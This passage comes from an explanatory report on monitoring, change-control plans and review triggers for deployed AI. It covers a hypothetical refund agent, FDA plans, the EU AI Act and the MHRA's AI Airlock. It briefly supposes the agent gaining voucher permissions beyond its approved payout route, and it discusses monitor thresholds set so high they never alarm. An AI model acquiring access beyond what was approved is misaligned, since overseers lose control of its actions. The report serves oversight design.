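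The shop's safety case, for example, claims that every payout goes through the refund service. If software compared the agent's permissions with the approved list every night, it would flag that claim the day the agent gained access to vouchers. A person would still have to decide whether to remove the access or rewrite the argument. The software would also check only the listed assumptions, so it could not fill in a branch missing from the original analysis.

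### A monitoring table for the refund agent

*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that a plan for monitoring medical AI settle in advance how often to measure, who is responsible, when to escalate, and whether to respond by investigating, recalibrating, rolling back or retiring the system. The shop could start with this table (the thresholds are invented).

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
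|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its instructions are the ones tested | Version recorded in the log | Any change | Switch off refunds until the tests pass again |
| The refund service is the only way to pay out | Nightly list of the agent's permissions | Any new permission | Remove it and ask for a review |
| Few damage claims are false | Intact or missing goods among random returns | 3 in a week | Staff approve every refund |
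| The supervisor reads carefully | Planted mistakes the supervisor catches | Fewer than 8 in 10 | Add a second reader |
| Customers ask about their orders | Share of conversations about anything else | 5% in a week | Read a sample, then test or block the new use |
| The trial is short | Date | Day 30 | Access ends unless the reviewer renews it |

Much depends on the thresholds. As before, the shop asks for the goods back in one in 20 refunds. Suppose that five false claims succeed in an ordinary week, and that fraud then grows to 60 a week, which costs $3,000. If the returns expose every false claim they select, the shop gets these results:

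| Threshold per week | Alarms in ordinary weeks | Chance of an alarm in a week with 60 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12 a year | 95% |
| 3 | About one every 17 years | 58% |
| 10 | Practically none | Under 0.1% |

A threshold of 3 gives the shop an 83% chance of an alarm within two weeks. If the threshold were 10, the shop could truthfully tell its reviewer that it monitors returns and has never had an alarm. Some honest customers won't bother to send back a broken mug, so the shop should measure how often this normally happens before it sets the threshold.

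### Approving future changes in advance

A developer can foresee some changes. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise them together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
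- an assessment of their impact

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new submission, as long as it follows the stated methods.

The 2024 version of FDA's guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical products, including software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions in images from a specific camera. The software's plan allows phones and tablets with cameras that meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer may add two phones that pass the tests, but it needs a new submission to add a heat-sensing camera. It also needs one for a version that patients use themselves, because that brings risks the plan doesn't cover.

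A manufacturer has to follow the method it described, even for a change it listed. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to check the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission.

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 if that information is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared the versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 detected 34. Of the 217 patients without it, version 2 correctly cleared 191 and version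 1 cleared 188. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Version 2 passed because the statistics ruled out a loss of more than 10 percentage points in either measure; the plan did not require an improvement. A 10-point loss in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients, which seems a lenient limit for a tool that already misses more than half. Small losses could also add up over a series of updates if the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before. FDA's patient monitor example avoids this by comparing updates with the original device.

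The patients' data were collected between 2005 and 2018. Reusing this data makes the comparison between versions fair, but it cannot show whether either version suits the patients and scanners of 2026.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers could not identify the barriers, but one may be that manufacturers cannot predict which changes will be most useful. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this point about innovative AI devices in the EU, where legislators are considering similar plans for medical devices.

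The EU's AI Act already has such an exception. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition has to be. An entry as vague as "periodic improvements to the model" would defeat the purpose of defining changes in advance.

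### What the Airlock concluded about change plans

The MHRA concluded from the Airlock that change plans work best when monitoring results determine whether a change may go ahead. The team for NHS England's discharge-summary tool, for example, tracks measures such as invented statements and missing information in ordinary use, and its procedure requires a new version to pass on the same measures before release.

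It is less clear whether a plan can cover a new underlying model. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, gives the example of an upgrade from Claude 3.7 to 4.6, and reports that change plans and monitoring worked well together in scenario tests with synthetic data at NHS England. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that small changes to prompts could often go into a plan, but a new version of the underlying model usually could not. Their caution seems justified, because a new model can behave in ways that nobody thought to test for.

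The MHRA also wants plans to cover rollback, the return to an earlier version. That may be easy, but workshop participants doubted that a hospital could always go back to working without AI, since its staffing and routines may have changed. A developer who relies on rollback should therefore rehearse it.

### When to require a new review

Changes in what the system can do, who uses it, whom it affects, or who checks its output are better triggers for review than the size of a technical change. For example, DeepX's idea of phasing out clinicians' checks would need review even if it required little technical change.

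Small changes also add up. Suppose the shop reviews any increase of 10% or more in the refund limit. Eight increases of 9% would roughly double the limit without triggering a review. The shop can prevent this by comparing each new limit with the last one the reviewer approved. Workshop participants agreed that plans should track cumulative change, but did not agree on how much change makes a new product.

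An expiry date catches changes that no trigger covers. It works best if access ends automatically, because people can postpone a reminder indefinitely. The right interval depends on how fast the system and its users change, so a fixed two-year limit like the one Buhl and colleagues mention could be too long for a model that gains new tools every month.

Staged release limits the damage while the developer learns. Suppose an update to the refund agent introduces a fault in 1 of every 500 conversations. If the shop uses the update in 1% of its 20,000 monthly conversations, it has only a 33% chance of encountering the fault that month. If it uses the update in 10%, the chance rises to 98%, with about four faulty conversations instead of the 40 that a full release would cause. The shop also has to recognise the fault when it happens, so releasing in stages without monitoring only delays the harm.

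Testers should also try the system outside its stated scope, since some users will. For the refund agent, they might write in an untested language or ask whether a cracked heater is safe to use. The agent passes if it hands the conversation to staff. Real conversations are the best source of such tests. The MHRA's expert committee warned that manufacturers who rely on artificial attacks may prepare for situations that rarely occur and miss the ordinary variety of real use.

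### The guidance on note-taking products

The MHRA applied some of these ideas to products like TORTUS in July 2026. In MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), the agency tells manufacturers to reassess whether the medical device rules apply every time they change the product. It gives nine examples, of which these four show where the boundary lies:

| Product | Medical device? |
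|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Does exactly the same, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, and a warning not to rely on them | Yes |

The warning in the last example makes no difference. The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, and it ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. Manufacturers should first try to remove the risk through design, then add protections such as TORTUS's Shell.

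Under the guidance, misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose, which also answers part of the question TORTUS raised in the Airlock.

The guidance leaves a gap in monitoring. A product that only summarises consultations may not be a medical device, and if it isn't, its maker has no duty under the device regulations to monitor it after release. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* describes the MHRA's proposal to introduce change plans in Britain, but the draft rules would cover only products that an outside body assesses. That excludes Class I devices, the category in which TORTUS placed itself. Hospitals that buy these products may have to write the monitoring into their contracts.

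### Signals that use is widening

Indicators tied to known assumptions can miss a use that nobody planned. Participants in the Airlock's workshop on intended purpose suggested looking for such uses in the manufacturer's performance data and in outside signals, such as customer reviews. From a review that praises a wellness app for "spotting my thyroid problem", the manufacturer could learn that someone had used the app to detect a disease, which it could not learn from accuracy figures. Participants also saw clinicians and the health system as "smoke detectors", because members of the public may not know what a product has been tested for. They wanted a way to report use outside the intended purpose, perhaps modelled on the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

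Participants in the workshop on change plans suggested detecting fading oversight by tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they give feedback. The MHRA's programme report adds a third measure, how heavily they edit the drafts. All three measures are ambiguous. A doctor who reviews a note in 20 seconds instead of 60 may have become careless or may have learned where the errors usually are. Planted errors, like those in the refund agent's table, would distinguish the two, but in a hospital someone would have to make sure none reached a patient's record.

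These suggestions come from workshops, and nobody has yet measured how early they would reveal a change in use. Acting on them can also have side effects. Participants worried that a product with strict limits would lose users to general-purpose chatbots without them. A manufacturer that blocks a popular but untested use should check where those users go.

### What the monitoring costs

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. With the lowest threshold in the fraud example, the shop would investigate about 12 ordinary weeks a year. That might be tolerable for one indicator, but 20 similar ones would produce about 240 alarms a year, nearly one every working day. The shop could keep the sensitive threshold for a quick first response, such as reading ten more conversations, and require stronger evidence for the switch-off.

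Frequent reviews can also discourage updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and expense of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes. The description of the model stays accurate, but patients and medical practice change. Reviewing only the change and the claims it affects would give manufacturers less reason to avoid updates.

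Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because the most informative records are often the most personal. The shop can count topics and refunds without keeping every conversation, but someone has to read some conversations to find out why a count has risen. The description should specify who may read them and when the shop deletes them. For a rare disease, even a table of results by hospital could identify a patient.

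Finally, firms have a reason to choose thresholds they will never cross. The MHRA wants manufacturers to justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and it wants the bodies that assess devices to agree to them in advance. A reviewer can also ask how often a threshold would have raised an alarm on last year's data, and how much harm could occur before it raised one. The shop's threshold of 10 would never have raised an alarm on that data, and at least $3,000 of harm a week could occur without raising one.
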